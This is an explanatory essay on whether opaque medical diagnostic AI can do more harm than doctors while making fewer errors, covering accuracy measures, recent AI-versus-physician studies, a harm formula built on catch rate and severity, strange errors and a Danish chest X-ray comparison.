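# Whether opaque medical AI can do more harm than doctors while making fewer diagnostic errors

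## Diagnostic accuracy, opaque systems and how often doctors and AI err

To diagnose a patient, doctors use the patient's own account, an examination, blood tests and scans to work out which condition explains the symptoms. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to build computer programs that can do this too. In 2025 and 2026, teams in Boston and at Microsoft reported programs that named the right condition more often than doctors working on the same cases. These programs are opaque systems, or black boxes, meaning that their users cannot find out why they gave a particular answer. The question is whether such a program can make fewer errors than doctors and still do patients more harm.

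KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The patient improved at first and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was not working. An AI model from OpenAI, given only the medical records, correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Researchers ran the model on the records afterwards, so its answer did not affect the patient's treatment.

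If a hospital let the model decide, it could use the model's error rate to estimate roughly how many patients would be misdiagnosed. The error rate doesn't show how ill a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient, whether anyone spots the mistake in time, or whether the same mistake is affecting patients in many other hospitals.

### What an accuracy figure counts

The error rate is the share of cases that a doctor or program diagnoses wrongly, so a lower rate means greater accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a clot in the lungs, two other measures distinguish missed disease from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the doctor or program correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the doctor or program correctly clears.

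Take 1,000 invented patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have a clot. A program gives each of them a score for how likely a clot is, and somebody has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. That cut-off is the decision threshold. Here is the same program at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Clots found | Clots missed | Correctly cleared | False alarms | Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
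|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 885 | 15 | 6.5% | 50% | 98.3% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 855 | 45 | 6.5% | 80% | 95% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 765 | 135 | 14% | 95% | 85% |

The program tells the two groups apart equally well in every row. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 30 more clots and raises 30 more false alarms, so the error rate stays the same. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds another 15 clots but raises 90 more false alarms, which more than doubles the error rate. The low threshold is therefore the least accurate of the three, though a doctor who is mainly afraid of missing a clot might well choose it. A program that cleared everybody would miss every clot, yet its error rate would be 10%, lower than that of the low threshold.

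Doctors also have thresholds, even if they never write them down. Some order a scan on a faint suspicion, while others wait. A comparison between a doctor and a program can therefore depend partly on the threshold each uses. If the doctor uses the low threshold and the program uses the middle one, the program has less than half the doctor's error rate but misses four times as many clots.

Whoever sets the program's threshold may be influenced by their own interests. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, the philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expected fear of legal liability to push manufacturers towards flagging too much. They were discussing software that searches a patient's records for whatever the doctor ought to read, but the same incentive would presumably apply to an alarm for clots.

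Diagnosis usually means choosing among several possible conditions, and the lupus patient could have had any of a long list. A wrong answer in such a case is a missed diagnosis of one disease and a false positive for another, so sensitivity has to be calculated separately for each disease. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, a paper on AI in health care, cites miss rates ranging from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. An emergency department that sees many heart attacks and very few spinal abscesses can have a low overall error rate and still misdiagnose most of its abscess patients.

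The measured error rate also depends on which answers count as correct. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the study that included the lupus patient, tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, and its list of candidates included the correct diagnosis in 78.3%. If very close or merely helpful suggestions also count, the figure is 97.9%. The error rate for the same set of answers is therefore 48%, about 22% or about 2% under these three standards.

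### Why a system can be opaque

A diagnostic program can be a black box to its users for three reasons. The company that sells it may keep its workings secret. The doctor may lack the training to understand a model that its engineers understand. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand, including its makers.

When a company keeps its system secret, a regulator or a court can, at least in principle, order it to disclose how the system works. Doctors who lack the training to understand a system can be taught, or can ask a colleague who knows some statistics. Neither remedy does much when a system is opaque because it is complex. Sparrow and Hatherley describe deep learning, the technique behind most current diagnostic AI, as the use of neural networks with multiple hidden layers between input and output. An engineer with full access to such a network can recompute every step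 between a patient's record and a diagnosis of lupus, but those calculations don't provide a medical reason for the diagnosis. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A checklist that adds two points for a fast pulse and one for recent surgery is interpretable even if the manufacturer keeps it secret.

This question is about opacity that comes from complexity. Opacity that comes from secrecy or from users' lack of training also matters in practice, and secrecy especially can stop outsiders from testing a product. But a harm that disclosure or a training course would remove is a weak argument against opaque AI as such.

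Some recent systems look more open than they are. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works as a virtual panel of specialists. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos* (2026) reports that different AI models analyse a case and compare their answers before the system settles on a diagnosis. A doctor could read a transcript of that discussion, but each panellist is still a large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text), and it is as hard as before to establish why it wrote what it did.

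### How doctors and patients use diagnostic AI

Diagnostic programs have begun to work without a doctor checking each case, though this is still rare. Sian Tsuei, a professor at the University of British Columbia who advises Canadian medical bodies on AI, gave two examples of AI replacing doctors' decisions in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm Than Good?*. Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients, handled the first episode of care for 100 people without a primary care physician having to step in. Utah is using AI to automate prescription renewals, which is a narrower job than diagnosis but also removes the doctor from a decision.

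More often the program is a second reader, used on the same scan or record that a doctor examines, and the doctor makes the final decision. Breast cancer screening is the most developed example. Tsuei points to randomised trials in which AI made screening more efficient without lowering its quality. The Boston researchers likewise tested their model for giving second opinions on emergency patients.

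The remaining use is the chatbot, which doctors and patients consult in ordinary language. A March 2026 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, cited in the same interview, found that one in three Americans consults AI for medical information and advice. According to Infobae, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says the company's Copilot and Bing receive 50 million health queries a day. Many of those queries will not concern diagnosis, but a patient who types in symptoms at home and decides not to seek care because of the reply has in effect relied on the program alone.

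The relevant error rate depends on how people use a program. Brodeur and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which 50 generalist physicians worked through six diagnostic cases, half of the physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 by itself earned a median of 92% of the marks, compared with 76% for physicians who could consult it and 74% for physicians with only conventional references. The physicians gained little from access to a program that outscored them. Other results are more encouraging. Tsuei mentions a randomised trial in *Nature* in which AI support improved the quality of primary care visits. Still, the error rate of a doctor using AI can't be inferred from the error rate of the AI alone.

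### How often doctors are wrong

Doctors' diagnostic errors are hard to count because someone has to decide afterwards what the doctor should have known. The US National Academy of Medicine counts as an error any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate it to the patient. The World Health Organization has adopted the same definition, according to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, which reviewed patient records from 21 English general practices, used a narrower test. It counted only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available, so a doctor who missed a disease that had not yet produced any telling sign had made no error.

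*Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* describes the often-cited figure of 5.08% as the share of American adults who experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, or about 12 million people. The estimate combines three large observational studies and is not the chance of an error at any one visit. A yearly share of adults is consistent with the arithmetic, since 12 million is 5.08% of about 236 million, roughly the adult population of the United States.

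The paper on AI in health care that cites the miss rates for heart attack and spinal abscess also applies a general error range of 5% to 20% to 1.3 billion American health care visits a year, which gives 65 to 260 million errors. That is between five and twenty-odd times the outpatient estimate. The range comes from autopsies and expert opinion, and there is little reason to think it holds for a routine visit about blood pressure tablets.

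*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that earlier studies found errors in 5% to 23% of inpatients, a wider range than the 5% to 13% found in outpatients. Much of that work looked at groups in which errors would be expected to be more common, such as patients in intensive care, patients who had to come back and patients who died, so the top of the range probably overstates the risk on an ordinary ward. Error rates also vary by specialty. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* gives 2% to 5% for radiology and pathology, where the diagnosis depends on reading an image, and up to 15% for fields such as family medicine and emergency care.

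The estimates for emergency departments are the least reliable. A report from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggested that emergency department doctors may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the overall estimates are extrapolated from four small studies, all from outside the United States. For ordinary care, roughly 5% to 15% seems a reasonable working range, although the studies behind it do not all measure the same thing.

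### How often current AI is wrong

In tests against AI, doctors do far worse than that. The Boston study is the better of the two main comparisons of 2026 because it used real patients, picked at random from the emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each read the written records of 76 patients as they stood at three points in time, and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them. When they tried to guess, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A list counted as right if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

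| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model led one physician by nine of the 76 patients and the other by thirteen. By admission it led the better physician by two, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The evidence that the model leads is therefore decent when little information is available, but weak once the test results are in.

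The study's funding came from public and charitable sources, namely the US National Institutes of Health, Harvard Medical School, the Macy Foundation and Stanford, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). One author works at Microsoft.

These were real patients, but no one treated them on the model's advice. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release because the model gave second opinions on paper and made no decisions in real time. It also worked from text alone and could not see the patient's face or scans. KIOS reports that Adam Rodman, one of the authors, told NPR the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in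 hospital. However, o1 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

Microsoft's comparison, published in *Science* in October 2026, is larger and further from actual patient care. It tested the company's own product, and Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology software to hospitals. The system starts with a short description of a case, requests more information or tests, and then commits to a diagnosis. On 304 complex cases from medical publications, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference works, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. On 325 records of real emergency patients, the figures were 80% and 47%. Both parts used simulated written exchanges, and when a record didn't contain the answer to a question, the software running the case could supply one.

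Most of that performance seems to come from the underlying language model. Infobae reports that GPT-5 without the panel got 78.9% of the complex cases right. Adding the MAI-DxO panel raised this by only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. On the emergency records, the panel barely changed accuracy or cost.

Clinicians reviewed 71 of those emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records are wrong about as often, some of the system's answers that were marked wrong were correct, and some that were marked correct matched a mistaken reference diagnosis. The doctors were scored against the same reference diagnoses, so the lead of Microsoft's system over them is probably more trustworthy than the 80% figure.

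These scores can't be compared with the 5% to 15% error rate for ordinary care. Journals publish cases because they are hard. In Microsoft's 2025 test, an earlier version scored 80% against 20% for generalist physicians, but The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* notes that a generalist would normally refer such cases to a specialist. The emergency records are more typical, but a triage diagnosis that differs from the final one is often not an error by the National Academy's definition, because the evidence was not yet available. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a Swiss hospital study, distinguishes such discrepancies from diagnostic errors for a similar reason. Comparing the AI's 20% error rate on emergency records with the 5% outpatient figure would wrongly suggest that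 the AI errs four times as often as doctors.

The tests also barely measure specificity. Microsoft's 2025 cases included no healthy people and no one with a harmless complaint, and both sets of emergency records cover only patients the hospital later admitted. None of them include patients who go home after their chest pain turns out to be a strained muscle, so they cannot show how often these systems would order a scan or a course of drugs for such patients.

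The evidence that AI outperforms doctors is much weaker for dangerous diagnoses. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the Boston study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that simple accuracy ignores differences in severity between diagnoses. They therefore separately tested performance on 18 teaching cases, each with a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Given the information available at triage, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the listed diagnoses. This was not significantly higher than the results for GPT-4, attending physicians or junior doctors, but a test with only 18 cases could easily have missed a real difference.

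## How fewer errors can add up to more harm

Even a single program can do more harm at a threshold where it makes fewer errors, as the 1,000 chest-pain patients show. Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed clot does 10, and that nobody notices either mistake in time. At the high threshold, the program misses 50 clots and raises 15 false alarms, which adds up to 515 units of harm. The middle threshold has the same error rate but results in 245 units. The low threshold has more than twice that error rate but results in only 185.

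To compare a program with a doctor, one more quantity is needed. People catch some wrong diagnoses before they hurt anyone, and they may catch a doctor's errors more or less often than a program's. Putting the pieces together gives a formula:

harm = patients × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

### The four factors

The number of patients times the error rate gives the number of wrong diagnoses. The catch rate is the share of these that somebody notices and corrects before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might look at the scan again, or a patient might come back because the tablets aren't working. One minus the catch rate is the share that nobody corrects in time.

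Severity is the average harm an uncorrected wrong diagnosis does to the patient. Some of these errors do no harm, for instance because the wrong disease has the same treatment as the right one, and they count as zero in the average.

If a doctor and an AI see the same patients, the number of patients doesn't affect which of them does more harm. But a cheap AI may also diagnose people who would otherwise have seen nobody. Total harm from wrong diagnoses can then rise simply because there are more diagnoses, and the fair comparison for those extra patients is with no care. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, worse than any language model they evaluated.

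Severity is the hardest factor to quantify. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reproduces the World Health Organization's definitions, which sort harm into grades. Mild harm involves minimal or short-term loss of function and needs little more than observation or minor treatment. Severe harm requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or causes major lasting damage. The grades rank injuries but don't specify how many mild injuries are as bad as one severe injury. Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 because their ranking of AI models stayed stable around those values. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

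### An invented case

Here is a doctor and an AI who each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. All the numbers are made up.

| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors | 50 | 40 |
| Severity (units per uncaught error) | 2 | 3 |
| Total harm (units) | 100 | 120 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the doctor but does 20% more harm. It has fewer uncaught errors, 40 compared with the doctor's 50, but each one does 50% more harm.

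Neither of the AI's disadvantages is enough alone to make it more harmful than the doctor. If its uncaught errors were only as severe as the doctor's, it would do 50 × 0.8 × 2 = 80 units of harm. If people caught its errors as often as they catch the doctor's, it would do 50 × 0.5 × 3 = 75. Either way, the AI would be safer than the doctor. But the two disadvantages multiply. The AI's errors go uncaught 1.6 times as often and do 1.5 times as much damage when they do, so an average AI error does 2.4 times as much harm as an average doctor's error, which is too much for halving the number of errors to offset.

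In this case, a low catch rate alone could not make the AI more harmful than the doctor. If nobody caught any of the AI's 50 errors and each did 2 units of harm, the total would be 100, the same as the doctor's. When people catch half of a doctor's errors, the AI's errors can get through at most twice as often. Severity can differ by much more. With equal catch rates, the AI would do more harm than the doctor if its uncaught errors did more than 4 units of harm each.

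The table's invented case disproves the general claim that whoever makes fewer diagnostic errors must do less harm. One small example is enough to disprove a general claim, as Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* after a critic called their own made-up examples toys. But the table is not evidence that o1, Microsoft's system or any other real AI has a catch rate of 20% or a severity of 3. Somebody could just as easily invent an AI whose errors were milder than a doctor's and easier to catch.

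### The break-even error rate

Given the two catch rates and severities, it is possible to work out how accurate the AI would have to be. The doctor does 0.10 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 units of harm per patient. The AI does its error rate × 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 times its error rate. The two are equal when the AI's error rate is 0.1 ÷ 2.4, about 4.2%. That is the break-even error rate, below which the AI does less total harm than the doctor. In general:

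break-even error rate = doctor's error rate × (harm per doctor's error ÷ harm per AI error)

where harm per error is (1 − catch rate) × severity.

In 1,000 patients, an AI that makes 41 errors does 98.4 units of harm, slightly less than the doctor, but one that makes 42 errors does 100.8 units, which is more than the doctor. At error rates between 4.2% and 10%, the AI is both more accurate and more harmful. A hospital that required only that an AI make fewer errors than its doctors would accept every system in that range.

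The AI could become less harmful than the doctors without becoming more accurate. If staff caught 17 of its 50 errors instead of 10, its harm would fall to 99 units with no change to the program. Reducing the severity of its errors to below 2.5 would also be enough, perhaps by not using it for the diseases where a mistake is most dangerous.

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical example in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023). An oncologist concludes that a cancer patient is eligible for chemotherapy, while a medical AI with the same data classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has got 950 of 1,000 such judgements right and the AI 990. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that these track records settle which answer is better justified. They argue that the nature of the errors also matters, because AI can make strange errors, which people would find radically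 wrong and which come from something in the data that people either can't see or think is irrelevant.

On these figures, the oncologist makes 50 errors and the AI makes 10, so the AI does more harm overall only if its errors are more than five times as harmful on average. If people catch both sets of errors equally often, that difference has to come entirely from severity. If they catch half of the oncologist's errors and none of the AI's, the AI's uncaught errors need only be more than 2.5 times as severe. The harm could also be spread very unevenly. If nine of the AI's ten errors each did as much harm as an average error by the oncologist, the tenth would have to do more than 41 times as much.

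Fewer errors seem unlikely to add up to more harm when the question is yes-or-no. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's example, the oncologist and the AI can make only the same two mistakes, giving chemotherapy to a patient who shouldn't have it or withholding it from one who should. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no medical answer can be radically wrong, and they expect the problem mainly where a system chooses among many diseases. They also admit that excluding models prone to strange errors would probably mean giving up some accurate ones, which is hard to justify where accuracy does more for patients. So they may well be right about justification, and the AI in their example may still do less harm than the oncologist.

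### How hospitals already score risks

Engineers have long used a similar calculation, called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways in which a process could go wrong and scores each for how often it happens, how bad the result would be and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Hospitals use the method on procedures that don't involve AI. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, for example, covers getting tissue samples from the operating theatre to the pathology laboratory.

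Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, rate the risks of an AI that reads scans by multiplying three scores, each from 1 to 10. They give a hardware failure 1 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 1 for difficulty of detection, for a total of 5. A wrong output from an unreliable model, such as a tumour missing from its list of findings, gets 3, 8 and 10, for a total of 240. These scores are illustrative, not measurements, but they show why an AI error can worry a hospital even when it is fairly rare. Mercolli and colleagues would lower the detection score if doctors reliably checked the output, so in their view a hospital can use an unreliable model safely if the steps around it are good enough.

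A risk priority number of 240 does not mean 48 times as much danger as one of 5. On their scale, a failure that happens more than 5% of the time gets the top occurrence score, so a doctor who is wrong in 10% of cases and one who is wrong in 40% would both score 10. Mercolli and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to multiply the three scores at all. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) recommend using a risk priority number to decide which problems to deal with first, but warn that it is not a measure of safety. The harm formula uses actual rates instead of scores, so its totals are meaningful if someone has measured those rates.

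That proviso is serious for the catch rate. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of an AI for detecting hip fractures in which the auditors left out the detection score because most of the risks would have been hard to detect in the hospital's existing routine, so nearly all would have received the same score. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a guide to spotting harms before anyone builds a system, also considers the frequency, severity and detectability of errors separately, and reserves its strongest precautions for errors that are both severe and hard to detect.

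### Why the averages can mislead

The formula works only if severity is averaged over the errors that got through, as it was in the invented case. Researchers often ask experts how much harm each wrong answer could do if someone acted on it, then average over all the errors, including those that a colleague would have caught. That average can't simply be combined with a catch rate from another study, because people may catch severe errors more or less often than mild ones.

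Some more invented detail shows how much this matters. Suppose a mild injury counts as 1 unit and a severe one as 11. Of the doctor's 100 wrong diagnoses, 90 would cause a mild injury and 10 a severe one if nobody caught them. For the AI's 50, the figures are 40 and 10. The averages are then 2 and 3 units, as before, and people still catch 50 of the doctor's errors and 10 of the AI's. The only thing that varies is which errors they catch:

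| Errors that people catch | Doctor's harm | AI's harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and severe equally often | 100 | 120 |
| Severe errors first | 50 | 40 |
| Mild errors first | 150 | 140 |

The AI does more harm than the doctor in the top row and less in the other two. If people caught the doctor's severe errors first but the AI's mild errors first, the gap would be far wider, with harm of 50 for the doctor and 140 for the AI. The error rates, catch rates and average severities are the same in all of these cases.

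Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, made the general version of this objection to a formula that the US government used to rank terrorist risks. The formula multiplied three quantities without allowing for correlations between them. Brown and Cox later wrote that such correlations can reverse the order in which such a formula ranks two risks, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the terrorism setting. For diagnosis, the remedy is to record for each error whether anybody caught it and what happened to the patient.

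The weight given to severe injuries relative to mild ones can also reverse the ranking. In the top row, the AI leaves 32 mild and 8 severe errors uncaught, compared with the doctor's 45 and 5. Using the AI therefore means 13 fewer mild injuries and 3 more severe ones, so it does more harm only if a severe injury is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a mild one. Given how the World Health Organization defines mild and severe, most patients would presumably choose a higher figure than that, and Wu and colleagues use 24. Choosing the figure requires a judgement about how bad the injuries are, which accuracy tests don't measure.

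The formula counts only wrong diagnoses, so it leaves out some harm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of the decisions AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis, found unsafe decisions behind correct final answers in all three of its case sources. If a patient has a dangerous and unnecessary procedure but is then diagnosed correctly, the formula doesn't count the harm from the procedure. Language models also tend to recommend more tests and referrals than the treating doctors do, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). A fuller comparison would include the harm from the AI's extra tests and the harm from tests that doctors wrongly omit.

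The formula also gives the same total whether 50 errors are scattered over many years and hospitals or all happen in one week because of a single fault, although the two situations may call for very different precautions.

### A doctor working with an AI

A third option is for a doctor to use the program. The pair has its own error rate, and how often its errors are caught and how severe they are may also differ from those of the doctor or the AI alone. The doctor may reject some of the AI's wrong answers but also some of its right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better, can add errors the doctor would not have made alone.

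The doctor's checking is also easy to count twice. If the doctor rejects a wrong suggestion from the AI before settling on a diagnosis, the doctor and the AI together have made no error, and their error rate is already lower as a result. Their catch rate should include only the errors that someone notices after they have made their joint diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of this third option with 101 general physicians. Each wrote treatment and follow-up plans for six cases, two with ordinary reference works, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans were scored with more weight on the more harmful mistakes. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. They often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the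 combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. The study compared written plans with lists drawn up by experts, so it did not measure diagnostic errors or injuries to patients. The results suggest that doctors who use AI can lose as much by ignoring good advice as by accepting bad advice, and measuring how often doctors catch the AI's errors would miss that loss.

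In the invented case, suppose the doctor and the AI together err in 6% of cases, others catch 40% of those errors, and each uncaught error does 2.5 units of harm. Together they then do 90 units of harm, less than either would do alone, although they make more errors than the AI alone. Now suppose the doctor accepts whatever the AI suggests, so that together they err in 5% of cases and each uncaught error does 3 units of harm. If colleagues then check less carefully because a doctor has signed off the diagnosis, and catch only 10% of the errors, the harm comes to 135 units, more than either would do alone.

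## Whether an AI's errors are worse than a doctor's, one for one

The AI in the invented case did 1.5 times as much harm per uncaught error as the doctor, but that number in the table was an assumption. Researchers would need to learn what happens to patients after errors by doctors and by AI to find the real number. They have tried to do this for doctors, but for AI they have mostly asked experts how bad a mistake would have been if someone had acted on it.

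### What doctors' errors do to patients

The first national estimate for the United States is that 795,000 people a year die or become permanently disabled after a doctor misses a dangerous disease or diagnoses it too late. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) puts the deaths at 371,000 and the disabilities at 424,000, with a plausible range for the total of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The disabilities are serious ones, such as losing a limb, going blind or suffering brain damage. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which Newman-Toker once led, helped fund the study.

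Nobody could track down all those patients, so the researchers calculated an estimate. For each of 15 diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, they multiplied the number of new cases a year, taken from hospital and cancer records, by the share of cases that doctors miss and the share of misses that end in death or serious disability. They then scaled up the result to cover other diseases. By this estimate, doctors miss about 11% of dangerous infections, cancers and vascular events (such as strokes and clots), and about 4% of patients with one of these conditions suffer serious harm because of a miss. The risk of such harm at any one visit to a doctor, for whatever reason, is below 0.1%.

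To compare doctors with AI, we need to know how often a single error leads to serious harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues took this rate from five earlier studies, in which 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors, or 30.8%, ended in death or permanent disability. They adjusted it for each disease, because missing some diseases, such as a tear in the aorta, usually does more damage than missing others. The 1,216 errors presumably include some that a doctor corrected in time. If so, the 30.8% measures harm per error, which is (1 − catch rate) × severity, rather than severity alone.

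*How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) says that those five studies may have overestimated or underestimated the harm per error. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are more likely to remember errors that caused serious harm. Two others reviewed the records of patients whom a screening method had flagged as likely to have been harmed. Both approaches would raise the estimate. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably lower it.

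Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object that the estimate assumes missing a secondary diagnosis (an additional condition on a patient's hospital record) does as much harm as missing the main disease. Counting only main diagnoses gives 549,000 serious harms a year, which they think is closer to the truth. They would also say that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them, because some patients would have died even with the right diagnosis.

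The critics themselves say that half a million serious harms a year would still be an enormous problem. But their objections weaken the 30.8% figure more than the national total. If, hypothetically, an AI's errors seriously harmed 20% of the patients affected, they would be less harmful than doctors' errors at 30.8%, but more harmful if the true figure for doctors were 15%. There seems to be no comparable count of deaths and disabilities per AI error.

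The average harm per error also depends on which diseases the errors fall on. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker says doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes, and that about 10% of stroke patients suffer serious harm as a result. An AI that made as many errors as doctors could do far more harm if more of its errors were on strokes and fewer were on sore throats.

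### Strange errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is nearly always right about which photographs show a cube, but who occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such an absurd mistake should make us doubt whether Roger knows about cubes, despite his excellent record. With most people, it is enough to know how often they are wrong, because everyone has a rough idea of the kinds of mistakes people make, but nobody has that background knowledge about a neural network.

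Rathkopf and Heinrichs use Roger to introduce strange errors. They call an error strange if its cause is subtle, meaning that people can't see it or think it irrelevant, and its result is radically wrong. In one experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Strange errors can also happen without tampering, since some ordinary photographs from the internet produce radical errors too.

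Rathkopf and Heinrichs think these errors happen because a network arranges the possible answers differently from the way people do. Someone unsure whether a blurry photograph shows an elephant might guess a hippopotamus, another large grey animal, but the network's second choice may be something no person would consider.

Their medical example is an AI that has learned to recognise hundreds of neurological problems from scans. A patient has a brain tumour, but some inscrutable pattern in the data leads the AI to diagnose meningitis. If doctors believed it, they would treat an infection the patient doesn't have while the tumour kept growing. This isn't a very convincing example of a radical error, because both diseases can cause headaches, vomiting and confusion, and a doctor might also mistake one for the other. A sprained ankle would be a much stranger diagnosis, but the AI couldn't make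 it because it chooses only among neurological problems.

### Whether strange errors are more harmful

*HLRS's The strangest error*, a blog reply to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, raises the possibility that some machine errors are much more damaging than human ones. Rathkopf and Heinrichs had hoped that a theory of how networks pick up odd patterns would let people anticipate strange errors. The reply argues that nobody can have such a theory, and that the only way to find out which patterns a network has picked up is to run it.

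Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that strange errors do more harm, since neither of the two conditions concerns harm. An error's strangeness depends on how different the wrong answer seems from the right one, while its severity depends on what the doctor does next. If an AI diagnosed prostate cancer in a six-year-old girl with tonsillitis, the error would be very strange but would probably do her no harm, because no doctor would act on it. By contrast, an ordinary human error, such as mistaking a clot in the lung for a pulled muscle, can kill the patient.

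Absurd errors may well be the easiest to notice, which would make an AI prone to them safer than its error rate suggests, but only if someone sees both the answer and the patient. Suppose an AI reads X-rays and sends out a report that just says "normal". The report looks the same whether the AI has missed a hairline crack or a bone broken in two, so nobody can tell that the error is absurd without looking at the X-ray.

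A better reason than strangeness to expect an AI's errors to be worse is that they could fall more often on the patients a mistake would harm most. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) that human experts put a great deal of effort into learning to recognise rare, dangerous and subtle forms of disease. A network trained only to be right as often as possible gives those forms no extra weight, so it could miss them more often than a doctor would, even if each mistake looks ordinary on its own.

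### Missed findings on Danish chest X-rays

The most direct test of whether AI errors are worse comes from Denmark. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared a commercial AI tool with radiologists' reports from four hospitals on 1,961 chest X-rays, one per adult patient, from the first twelve days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists who didn't know the AI's results found abnormalities in 1,231 of the X-rays.

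The hospital reports had missed 158 of those 1,231, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it also missed 158. One radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether the AI or the report had made it. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew about the finding, or insisted on another scan. It was clinically significant if the finding called for some action, and insignificant if it called for none.

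| Grade of missed finding | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

About 17% of the AI's misses were critical, compared with 9% of the reports' misses. The AI had critical misses on 2.2% of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, and the reports on 1.1%. That difference is statistically significant (P = 0.01), while the differences in the other two grades are not.

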